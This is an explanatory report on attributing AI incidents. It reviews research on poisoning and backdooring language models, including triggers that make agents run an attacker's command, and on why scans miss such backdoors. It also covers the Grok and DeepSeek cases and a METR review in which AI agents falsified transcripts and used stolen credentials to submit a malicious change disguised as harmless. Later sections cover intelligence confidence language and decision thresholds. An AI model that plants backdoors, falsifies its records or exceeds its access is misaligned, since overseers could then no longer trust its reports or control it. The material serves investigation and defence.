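Earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model means a huge amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough for models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

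The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data on command.

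A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn three small models into agents. The backdoor was designed to make the agents respond to a trigger by running a command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine. When the trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company, which could easily occur in normal work, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

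The poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not have exposed them. A person skimming the data would probably have missed the poison too, because much of it read like routine technical documentation.

Most of these results required far more poison than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues mainly used 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (fragments of words), while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to about 420,000. But Hu and colleagues had some success with 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. The attack also worked better on larger models, although this trend may not continue beyond 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

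Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. The two experiments differed in when the researchers planted the backdoor and what it did, so it's hard to say why the results differed. A developer who cites later clean training to rule out poisoning should have to show that the training worked on that model.

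### Why a search can miss a backdoor

Investigators can also search the finished model. One scanner lets a model generate text freely, in case it repeats a trigger it memorised in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this idea on a model with a hidden behaviour connected to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to it. The samples were short, and thousands more might have given better clues.

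Other tools look for unusual activity inside the model as it handles a particular input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that existing tools did well against a simple trigger, but some performed close to chance against a more complex one, and their performance fell on a model trained to evade them. The paper's own method kept working. Attackers will presumably adapt to the new method too, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

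After an incident, the logs may contain the input that set off the behaviour, which a routine scan lacks. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such inputs can help investigators reconstruct a backdoor's trigger rule if the attacker planted it only by supplying poisoned examples. The training process must have learned from those examples which inputs are triggers. An investigator who has the weights and an equally large set of examples, sorted into triggers and harmless inputs, can run the same process and learn a rule about as accurate as the attacker's own backdoor. However, the proof doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, and a single bad answer provides only one of the examples needed for the reconstruction.

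A dishonest developer can hide a backdoor much better than an outsider can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and it sells this service to customers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank could not find any input on which the backdoored model and an honest version differ, even if it queried both for as long as is practical. For some simple types of model, no practical test would reveal the backdoor even if the bank had the weights and the training data.

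*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for a restricted class of deeper networks, and it holds even against investigators with unlimited computing power. In these networks, a fixed random layer compresses n input numbers into m. Any test for telling a backdoored network from one without a backdoor can beat guessing by only about √(m/n), ignoring some smaller factors. This advantage is close to zero when m is much smaller than n. The owner of the backdoor can take any input and find a different one that the network treats as almost the same, which nobody else can feasibly do.

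Neither proof covers the large language models in the 2026 incidents. But if their assumptions hold, no test can find every backdoor in every kind of model. Both proofs concern someone who controls training, so they matter most when the suspect is the developer or an insider. Investigators then need to find out who had access to the training run, and whether an independent party can repeat it and get the same model.

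### Grok and the unauthorised edit

xAI's explanation for Grok's remarks about "white genocide" involved a much simpler change. The company stated that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025. It added that this person had got round its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reported that xAI blamed a "rogue employee" but did not identify one.

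The dispute was over whether anyone senior had wanted the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, often shares claims of disproportionate violence against white people. The Star's report on the May incident (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed its staff in February, after Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Two such episodes in three months could mean either that xAI had poor control over its prompts or that it found employees convenient to blame, and the published evidence fits both explanations.

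According to SpaceDaily, Grok wrote in a reply to one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. This doesn't help identify who was responsible, because a model with such an instruction in its prompt would probably write the same thing whoever had added the instruction.

The edit history, the approval records and the sign-in data for the account that made the change could probably settle the question, but xAI held all of them. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms that they later appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Publishing them should help outsiders notice another strange instruction, but it does not show who wrote the one in May. Platformer also reported that someone had deleted many of the offending replies, so part of the public record was gone within hours.

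Even when investigators find the edit, they can't assume that whoever made it wanted the result. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The July output may have been a side effect of an instruction meant to do something else, unlike the May edit, which by xAI's account directed Grok to give the political response that it gave.

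### DeepSeek: sabotage or side effect?

Side effects are harder to recognise when they come from training. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on 50 programming tasks, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19 per cent of the model's answers had security flaws when the prompt contained no such details, and 27.2 per cent did when the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet". Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

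CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, even though the pattern could easily look like a backdoor that punishes China's critics. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had taught it to associate these names with bad things, and that this had affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others.

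Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If someone trained the model to write insecure code | If it is a side effect of political training |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Flawed code appears alongside these names | The names appear in political material, without flawed code |
| Other tasks | Only code gets worse | Letters, sums and advice may get worse too |
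| Type of flaw | The code works but has weaknesses an attacker could use | The errors are mixed, and some of the code does not run |
| Saved copies from different stages of training | The flaws appear after the model learns from sabotaged code | The flaws appear after the political training |
| A similar model given only the political training | Its code stays the same | Its code gets worse |

DeepSeek would have to provide the training data and the saved copies. Outsiders could run the other tests, since they can download the model and train a comparable one. If political training alone made another model's code worse, sabotage would not be needed to explain the result, though someone at DeepSeek could still have attempted it.

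The little evidence available favours a side effect rather than deliberate sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a financial institution in Tibet contained several security flaws but was not valid in its programming language, and a saboteur gains little from code that doesn't run. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests for Falun Gong, although a model designed to plant weaknesses in its enemies' software should accept such requests.

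The size of the effect is uncertain. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 combinations of details, so 27.2 per cent means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results. If so, some of the gap is luck, because the most extreme of 121 results will usually overstate the real difference. An AI judge scored the answers, and it was 91 per cent accurate on 85 that a person had also scored. The finding that several politically sensitive names had the same effect is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

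Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman and sponsor of a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, still told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. But CrowdStrike had measured a change in code quality, and its best guess was that nobody had intended it.

### When the transcript is false

In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some of the records. This creates the same problem for investigators as tampering, although it was not tampering in the strict sense because no person made the changes. METR found falsified entries in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. The real number is probably higher, because METR used an AI classifier to find these cases and later came across several that the classifier had missed.

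METR did not see the agents write about deceiving human investigators, as opposed to the automatic scorer, and the false entries it found were small and obvious. Skilful ones would be harder to find, so METR may have missed some. But it argues that if agents had gone much further, it would have expected to see some moderately skilful attempts, and it found none.

METR also checked the transcripts against the agents' message board. It chose 100 messages at random, looked for the recorded action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But many of their transcripts have gaps, so METR believes it has records of only slightly more than 90 per cent of that activity. The agents could also have tampered with the board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator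 access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

Investigators who replay a false transcript will test the model in a situation that never occurred, and the model's later reasoning may refer to events that did not happen. Before starting any experiments, they should compare the transcript with a second record that the agent could not access, such as the victim's network logs.

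METR's reliance on AI agents for the analysis adds another source of error. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A more worrying error was in an AI's summary of how an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The summary did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI to review the episode, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too bad.

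METR did not catch its AI analysts lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in six days. Having another developer's model repeat the work would help, because a model that took no part in the attack may miss different things. Where the two models disagreed, people could read the original transcripts.

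### People posing as agents

Sometimes investigators doubt that an AI acted at all, and the speed of the actions can help them check. The Hugging Face attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds around the clock. A person couldn't keep up that pace, but an ordinary automated program could.

Speed doesn't help identify who was behind a single blog post. The post attacking the matplotlib maintainer would look the same to a reader whether an agent wrote it on its own, an agent wrote it on its operator's instructions, or the operator wrote it. The operator later came forward anonymously, but that doesn't settle the question, because an operator who had written or ordered the post would have an obvious reason to blame the agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid's low rating of the case for who acted is therefore sensible.

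A model's provider could often settle such a case if it still had its logs and knew which account to check. It could find out whether the text came from its model and what instructions the operator had given beforehand. But if the operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the operator has the only logs and can edit them before showing them to anyone.

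## What do likelihood and confidence mean in a public finding?

An investigator whose only logs come from a suspect may still have a best guess about the cause. To report that guess honestly, the investigator has to state its likelihood, which is how probable it is, and separately how much confidence it deserves, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. US intelligence agencies have a written rule for keeping the two separate, though they don't always follow it.

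### Directive 203

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, governs how analysts in the US intelligence agencies write up their judgements. Likelihood, in the directive, is how probable an event or development is. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the source material, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Analysts who express likelihood in words must choose from one of two sets of terms:

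| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale runs from 1 to 99 per cent, so no term on it means certainty. "Likely" covers a wide range, from slightly above 50 per cent to almost 80 per cent.

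Analysts who give a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, explains that sentences containing both had confused senior officials. Analysts must also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what new information would change their minds. If a judgement differs from an earlier one, they must say so and explain why.

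The directive does not define low, moderate and high confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, every agency gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk that someone had planted false information. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. ODNI has published a general scale, which the security company Sophos adapted for its own reports in *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the polling-date case.

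| Confidence | What it signifies | What the election agency might have |
|---|---|---|
| High | Consistent, good information from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little risk of deception | Its own logs, the model provider's records and a series of reruns, all supporting the same cause |
| Moderate | Credible and plausible information that lacks enough quality or corroboration for a higher level | Its own logs, which nobody else has checked |
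| Low | Fragmented, old or poorly corroborated information, doubtful sources, or many assumptions | Some screenshots and one odd log entry |

Sophos warns that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. The level of confidence also depends on access, as in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of a financial firm.

Likelihood and confidence are separate but related. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an imaginary country, Sylvania, that may be about to invade its neighbour. An analyst can sensibly call the invasion probable with moderate confidence, but calling it almost certain with low confidence makes no sense, because poor evidence can't justify a probability above 95 per cent.

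ODNI has amended the directive since 2015 to strengthen the role of the official who hears complaints about biased analysis and to make training annual, but the probability terms remain. There is no sign of a rewrite in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still dated this one January 2015, but this is weak evidence because the list omits an earlier amendment.

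A former analyst, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, proposes four probability categories instead of seven and recalls that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used the official framework. Four categories would be easier to use, but Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad categories made them less accurate.

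### The polling date in numbers

Suppose the election agency has just started investigating and has two findings. The assistant denied telling voters that polling day was Wednesday, and someone edited the assistant's documents without recording their name or reason. The agency considers three explanations: the model made a mistake, a person tampered with the documents, or the model deceived voters. All the numbers in this example are invented.

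The agency initially puts the probability of a mistake at 85 per cent, tampering at 10 per cent and deception at 5 per cent. It then estimates how probable each finding would be under each explanation. A model that had misread the date, or had read a false one, would have no indication that it had misled anyone, so the agency gives the denial a 30 per cent probability in both cases. It expects a deceptive model to deny the error 90 per cent of the time. It expects to find an unexplained edit in 60 per cent of tampering cases, since some intruders would hide their edits, and in only 2 per cent of other cases.

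The agency combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities. It multiplies the three numbers in each column and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.024.

| | Mistake | Tampering | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the denial | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the unexplained edit | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
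| Product | 0.0051 | 0.0180 | 0.0009 |
| Result | about 21% | 75% | about 4% |

The edit, which is 30 times as probable under tampering as under a mistake, has raised the probability of tampering from 10 to 75 per cent. The figure of 30 is a likelihood ratio. The denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the same two explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Without the edit, the denial would have raised the probability of deception from 5 to only about 14 per cent.

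On the directive's scale, tampering is now "likely". But the result depends heavily on the 2 per cent, which is a guess about how carefully the agency's staff keep records. If they often correct documents without noting it, the agency might find an unexplained edit in 20 per cent of cases where no one had tampered. The result would then be about 65 per cent for a mistake, 23 per cent for tampering and 12 per cent for deception. Tampering becomes less likely than not if innocent edits turn up in more than 6 per cent of such cases.

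A conclusion can be likely and still deserve low confidence. The agency could report, "Someone probably tampered with the assistant's documents. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we do not know how often our staff change documents without recording it."

The agency could find out fairly easily. Suppose it checks the documents for 300 districts where voters got the right date and finds unexplained edits in six. That is 2 per cent, so the likelihood of tampering stays at 75 per cent, but the agency can be more confident in that figure because it has replaced a guess with a count.

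The agency should have included its doubts about the 2 per cent rate in the calculation from the start. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true rate is 20 per cent, the probability of tampering is 61 per cent, which is still "likely". If it thinks the two rates are equally plausible, the probability falls to 35 per cent, because finding an unexplained edit is itself evidence that such edits are common. Serious doubt about the evidence therefore lowers the likelihood of a striking conclusion, which is why a finding should not pair "almost certain" with "low confidence". The confidence level is still useful because it indicates how far the likelihood may move when someone checks the evidence.

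The multiplication also assumes that the two findings are independent once the explanation is fixed. If someone did tamper with the documents, for example, finding the edit would not make the denial any more or less probable. This assumption could easily be wrong, because a person who planted a false date might also have planted an instruction to deny it. If the denial had a probability of 0.9 in tampering cases that left a visible edit, the probability of tampering would be 90 per cent instead of 75.

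The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a faulty setup. A clerk with permission to edit the documents might have typed the wrong day and forgotten to log the change, which would leave the same trace as tampering. Including that possibility would lower the probability of tampering below 75 per cent.

### The origin of COVID-19

US agencies have had to publicly express this sort of judgement about the origin of COVID-19. They all considered both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory-related incident plausible. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments, favoured natural exposure with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. By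 June 2023, the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, and the CIA was undecided (ODNI, 2023).

ODNI attributed the disagreement largely to how the agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. The agency with moderate confidence in a laboratory incident gave weight to the inherent risk of work on coronaviruses. Those that favoured natural exposure gave weight to the many ways people could catch the virus from animals and to signs that Chinese officials had not known about the virus beforehand. The arguments about risk and exposure are largely about starting probabilities, so the agencies could look at similar evidence and still disagree.

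Several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell ill in autumn 2019, which attracted a lot of attention. ODNI concluded that this neither supported nor refuted either explanation, because many illnesses could have caused the researchers' symptoms. In the terms of the polling example, the likelihood ratio of this evidence was about 1.

In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 more likely came from a laboratory. It had no new intelligence and had reanalysed what it already had, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. A senior official said in KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* that the agency's outgoing director, William Burns, had asked analysts for a clear determination. Such a request is defensible, since Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to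 reduce the risk of being wrong. But when analysts have to choose a side on thin evidence, readers must rely mainly on the confidence level to see that the evidence is thin.

The CIA's statement made that warning easy to miss because it combined low confidence and "more likely" in one sentence, which the directive forbids in analysts' reports. ODNI's own 2021 summary had done the same, reporting low confidence that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". "More likely" is also not a term on the official scale, and if there were only two explanations, a probability of 51 per cent would be enough to make one more likely than the other.

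CBS News kept "low confidence" in its headline. KSL and FOX 5 DC (*CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin*, 2025) left it out of theirs but mentioned it in the story. The *Daily Mail* headline left out both the confidence level and the likelihood, saying that the virus "DID" come from a Chinese lab. Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated that headline misleading. Four headlines can't represent the whole press, but they show that a confidence level in the agency's own sentence may not reach people who read only the headline.

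Politicians were no more careful. The Republican senator Tom Cotton welcomed the CIA's conclusion and said the most important thing now was "to make China pay". Later that year, the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) had the subtitle "The True Origins of Covid-19". People can also read uncertainty as ignorance. In 2021 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, said the intelligence agencies could have shortened their summary to "we don't know", according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*. He ignored several points the agencies broadly agreed on, including that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

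An AI company or election agency that wants others to repeat its uncertainty along with its finding should therefore put the uncertainty in the main claim. "We do not yet know why the assistant gave the wrong date, and tampering is the leading explanation" is harder to turn into an accusation than "We assess with low confidence that tampering is likely."

### How readers interpret the words

Intelligence officials learned long ago that they did not understand each other's probability words. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When an official asked what this meant, Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged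 from 20% to 80%.

A fixed scale does little for readers who don't have it in front of them. Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203 and asked what probabilities the terms meant. Some saw only the words, some could open the scale in a new window, some could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and some saw it in brackets after the term. On average, interpretations matched the official range 32 per cent of the time when people saw only the words and 66 per cent of the time when the range was in brackets. The other two formats made no substantial difference, presumably because many people did not look.

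A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues, 2014), found a similar problem with reports on climate change. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries tended to interpret the reports' probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists had intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the text gave numbers beside the words. So a laboratory that calls a cause "very unlikely" may leave many readers thinking it more likely than the laboratory meant.

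Analysts have been slow to use numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, especially when it comes from gaps in their knowledge. Words do have one advantage over a figure like "75 per cent", which can make a set of guesses look like a measurement. A reasonable compromise is to give the range and explain where it comes from.

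*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether organisations lose trust by admitting uncertainty, as many of them fear. The experiments involved 5,780 people in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with either a single figure or a figure accompanied by a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

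Governments that appear certain can lose more trust later than those that admit uncertainty. *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 328 British adults saw a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Half saw a version that sounded certain, and half saw one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then received conflicting information. Trust in the government fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had seen the certain version, a fairly small but noticeable difference.

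Neither experiment involved an accusation or an AI company, and a company that investigates its own product may start with less trust to lose. The second experiment is still relevant to AI incidents because early explanations of them often change. In July 2026, Anthropic first put most of the blame on the test setup, in a sentence that gave neither a probability nor a confidence level. If Anthropic had called this explanation likely and said its confidence would be low until it ran more experiments, the reversal in September would have looked more like the expected result of further work.

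### What forensic scientists report instead

Forensic scientists often avoid giving the probability of a cause. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) that they report a likelihood ratio instead. For example, a scientist who has compared glass on a suspect's coat with a broken window reports how many times more probable the match is if the suspect broke the window than if someone else did. The scientist leaves the court to combine this ratio with the rest of the case and judge how likely it is that the suspect broke the window.

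The election agency could likewise report that the unexplained edit is 30 times more probable if someone tampered with the documents than if the model made a mistake. Under the European guideline, ratios between 10 and 100 count as moderate support, and ratios between 2 and 10 as weak support. If innocent edits are common, the ratio falls from 30 to 3, and the support falls from moderate to weak. The denial also has a ratio of 3, so it is weak support for deception over a mistake.

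This approach shows which part of the conclusion comes from the evidence, but people can easily mistake a ratio of 30 for a finding that tampering is 30 times more probable than a mistake. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. The agency started out thinking a mistake 8.5 times more probable than tampering, so taking the edit into account makes tampering only about 3.5 times more probable than a mistake.

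People can treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Martire, Kemp, Watkins and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, gave people a summary of a theft trial with expert evidence of varying strength. When the expert offered weak support for guilt, participants tended to become less convinced that the accused was guilty, especially if the expert used words rather than numbers. They may have expected stronger evidence and counted its absence in the defendant's favour. If the election agency announced "weak support for tampering", some voters might likewise conclude that there was no tampering.

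A likelihood ratio does not remove the need for a confidence level either. Lund and Iyer (2017) argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that an expert's ratio depends on personal choices and assumptions, and that experts should show how much it varies under other reasonable ones. For some DNA evidence, the expert can at least use large databases to estimate how common a profile is. The agency can count innocent edits in its own records, but nobody has a database of deceptive models showing how often they deny what they did.

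### Starting probabilities that nobody can look up

Investigators of AI incidents need a starting estimate of how likely each cause is, but there is little agreement on what it should be. An insurer can estimate the chance that a fire was arson from thousands of earlier fires whose causes investigators established. The ratings by Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that hardly any AI incidents have a settled cause, so a count of past cases of tampering and deception would consist mostly of guesses. Organisations also replace models every few months, and the record from one model may not apply to the next.

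Even with good records, the agency would have to decide which cases to compare with its own, and it could defend either a broad or a narrow set. Most wrong answers from chatbots are mistakes, so if the agency compares this error with all wrong answers, the probability of tampering starts well below 10 per cent. If it considers only wrong polling dates that reached a single opposition district in the last week before an election, tampering seems much more plausible, but there may be no earlier cases to count.

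Laboratory tests do not give investigators a reliable starting probability for deception either, because the results partly reflect quirks of the test. Gupta and colleagues showed how much the scoring rules matter. They also trained a model on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic tastes, and a judge still counted 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned.

The choice matters a great deal in the polling case. The table keeps the starting figure for deception at 5 per cent, adjusts the one for a mistake to make up the rest, and then applies the same two findings.

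| Starting probability of tampering | Result if innocent edits are rare (2%) | Result if innocent edits are common (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 75% | 23% |
| 30% | 92% | 53% |

Three reasonable people could therefore accept every fact the agency has found and still disagree whether tampering is unlikely, likely or very likely. If they also disagreed about the edits, their answers could range from 5 to 92 per cent. Reporting only the middle figure would hide most of the disagreement. The agency should publish the starting probabilities and the likelihood ratios along with the result, so that people can see which assumption they are disputing. It should also write down the starting probabilities before it knows what the evidence suggests, when it is less tempted to choose figures that give a convenient answer.

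Stronger evidence makes the starting point matter less. Suppose that, instead of the edit, the agency found that someone had signed in to a staff account from an unknown computer minutes before the date changed. If such a sign-in were about 220 times as probable under tampering as under either of the other explanations, even someone who first put the probability of tampering at 2 per cent would have to raise it to about 80 per cent.

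## How much evidence is enough to contain, report or accuse?

People who agree that someone probably tampered with the election agency's documents may still disagree about what the agency should do next. A 75 per cent chance of tampering is more than enough for some decisions but far too low for others, because some decisions do more harm if they are wrong.

### The decision rule

The agency can get a decision wrong in two ways. It can act when nobody tampered with anything, at a cost F, or it can hold back when somebody did, at a cost M. If the probability of tampering is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

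p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so the agency doesn't need to express them in money or votes. The harm values below are invented.

| Decision | F | M | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | 1 | 20 | about 5% |
| Report the suspicion confidentially to cyber investigators | 1 | 5 | about 17% |
| Publicly accuse a foreign state | 20 | 1 | about 95% |

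If the agency pauses the assistant for no reason, voters have to look up the date somewhere else for a day or two. If it leaves a sabotaged assistant running in the last week before an election, people may lose their votes. With an accusation, acting too soon is the greater risk. A false accusation could provoke retaliation and is hard to take back, while waiting does little harm because the agency can still accuse someone next month with better evidence.

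At 75 per cent confidence, the expected loss is 0.25 from pausing and 15 from not pausing. For an accusation, it is 5 from accusing and 0.75 from staying silent. The same finding therefore justifies the pause and the confidential report but not the accusation.

The rule also makes some disagreements about probability less important. With different assumptions about tampering and record-keeping, the agency's estimate could fall anywhere from 5 to 92 per cent. That whole range is above the threshold for a pause (only just, at 5 per cent) and below the threshold for an accusation. People who can't agree whether tampering is unlikely or very likely could therefore still agree that a pause is justified and an accusation isn't.

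The accusation is even harder to justify than these figures suggest, because the 75 per cent is the chance that *somebody* tampered with the documents. If the agency thinks a foreign state is responsible in half of such cases, an accusation has a less than 40 per cent chance of being correct. A clerk's typing error or a confused model would also be a good reason for the pause, which makes it easier to justify.

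Confidence helps the agency decide whether to wait, although it is not part of the formula. A low-confidence estimate may change a lot after a simple check, such as counting unexplained edits in other districts. The agency should do that check before it makes an accusation it can't withdraw. It should not delay the pause to do the check, because the pause is easy to reverse and polling day is close.

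### Who sets the costs

F and M are judgements about whose losses count and how much. Someone who wants a particular decision can accept the investigators' probability and still get that decision by changing F or M. Suppose the governing party wants to blame a foreign state and argues that silence would encourage more attacks. If it raises M from 1 to 20, the threshold for an accusation falls from 95 to 50 per cent. The company that supplied the assistant could do the opposite and raise F by describing a short pause as a disaster for public trust in AI.

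The people who choose the numbers often aren't the ones harmed by mistakes. A wrongful accusation mostly hurts the accused, and a late pause mostly hurts voters. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) points out that a country wins no allies by punishing parties who may be innocent, and that such errors can lead to more errors as governments grow more hostile to each other. An official who considers only this week's headlines will leave those harms out of F.

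The agency can make this harder by writing down F and M before the evidence comes in, and by having different people estimate those values and the probability. Outsiders can also infer from a decision how the two errors were weighed. Anyone who accuses a foreign state at 75 per cent confidence is treating a false accusation as no more than three times as bad as a missed one. If officials would be embarrassed to defend that ratio in public, they probably should not make the accusation.

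### Solar Sunrise, 1998

On 3 February 1998 an Air Force team told the FBI that someone was breaking into military computers, in a case investigators code-named Solar Sunrise. At the time, Iraq had closed several sites to UN weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment*, the Senate testimony of the FBI's Michael Vatis (1999), reports that the intruders got into at least 200 unclassified military systems, including some at seven Air Force bases and four Navy installations. The military needed these systems for logistics, administration and accounting, and so for sending troops abroad.

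Many people in government believed that Iraq was responsible. The National Security Archive (2023), which published declassified records of the case, gives three reasons. The intrusions came just as the troops were leaving, they systematically targeted the Defense Department, and some of them passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

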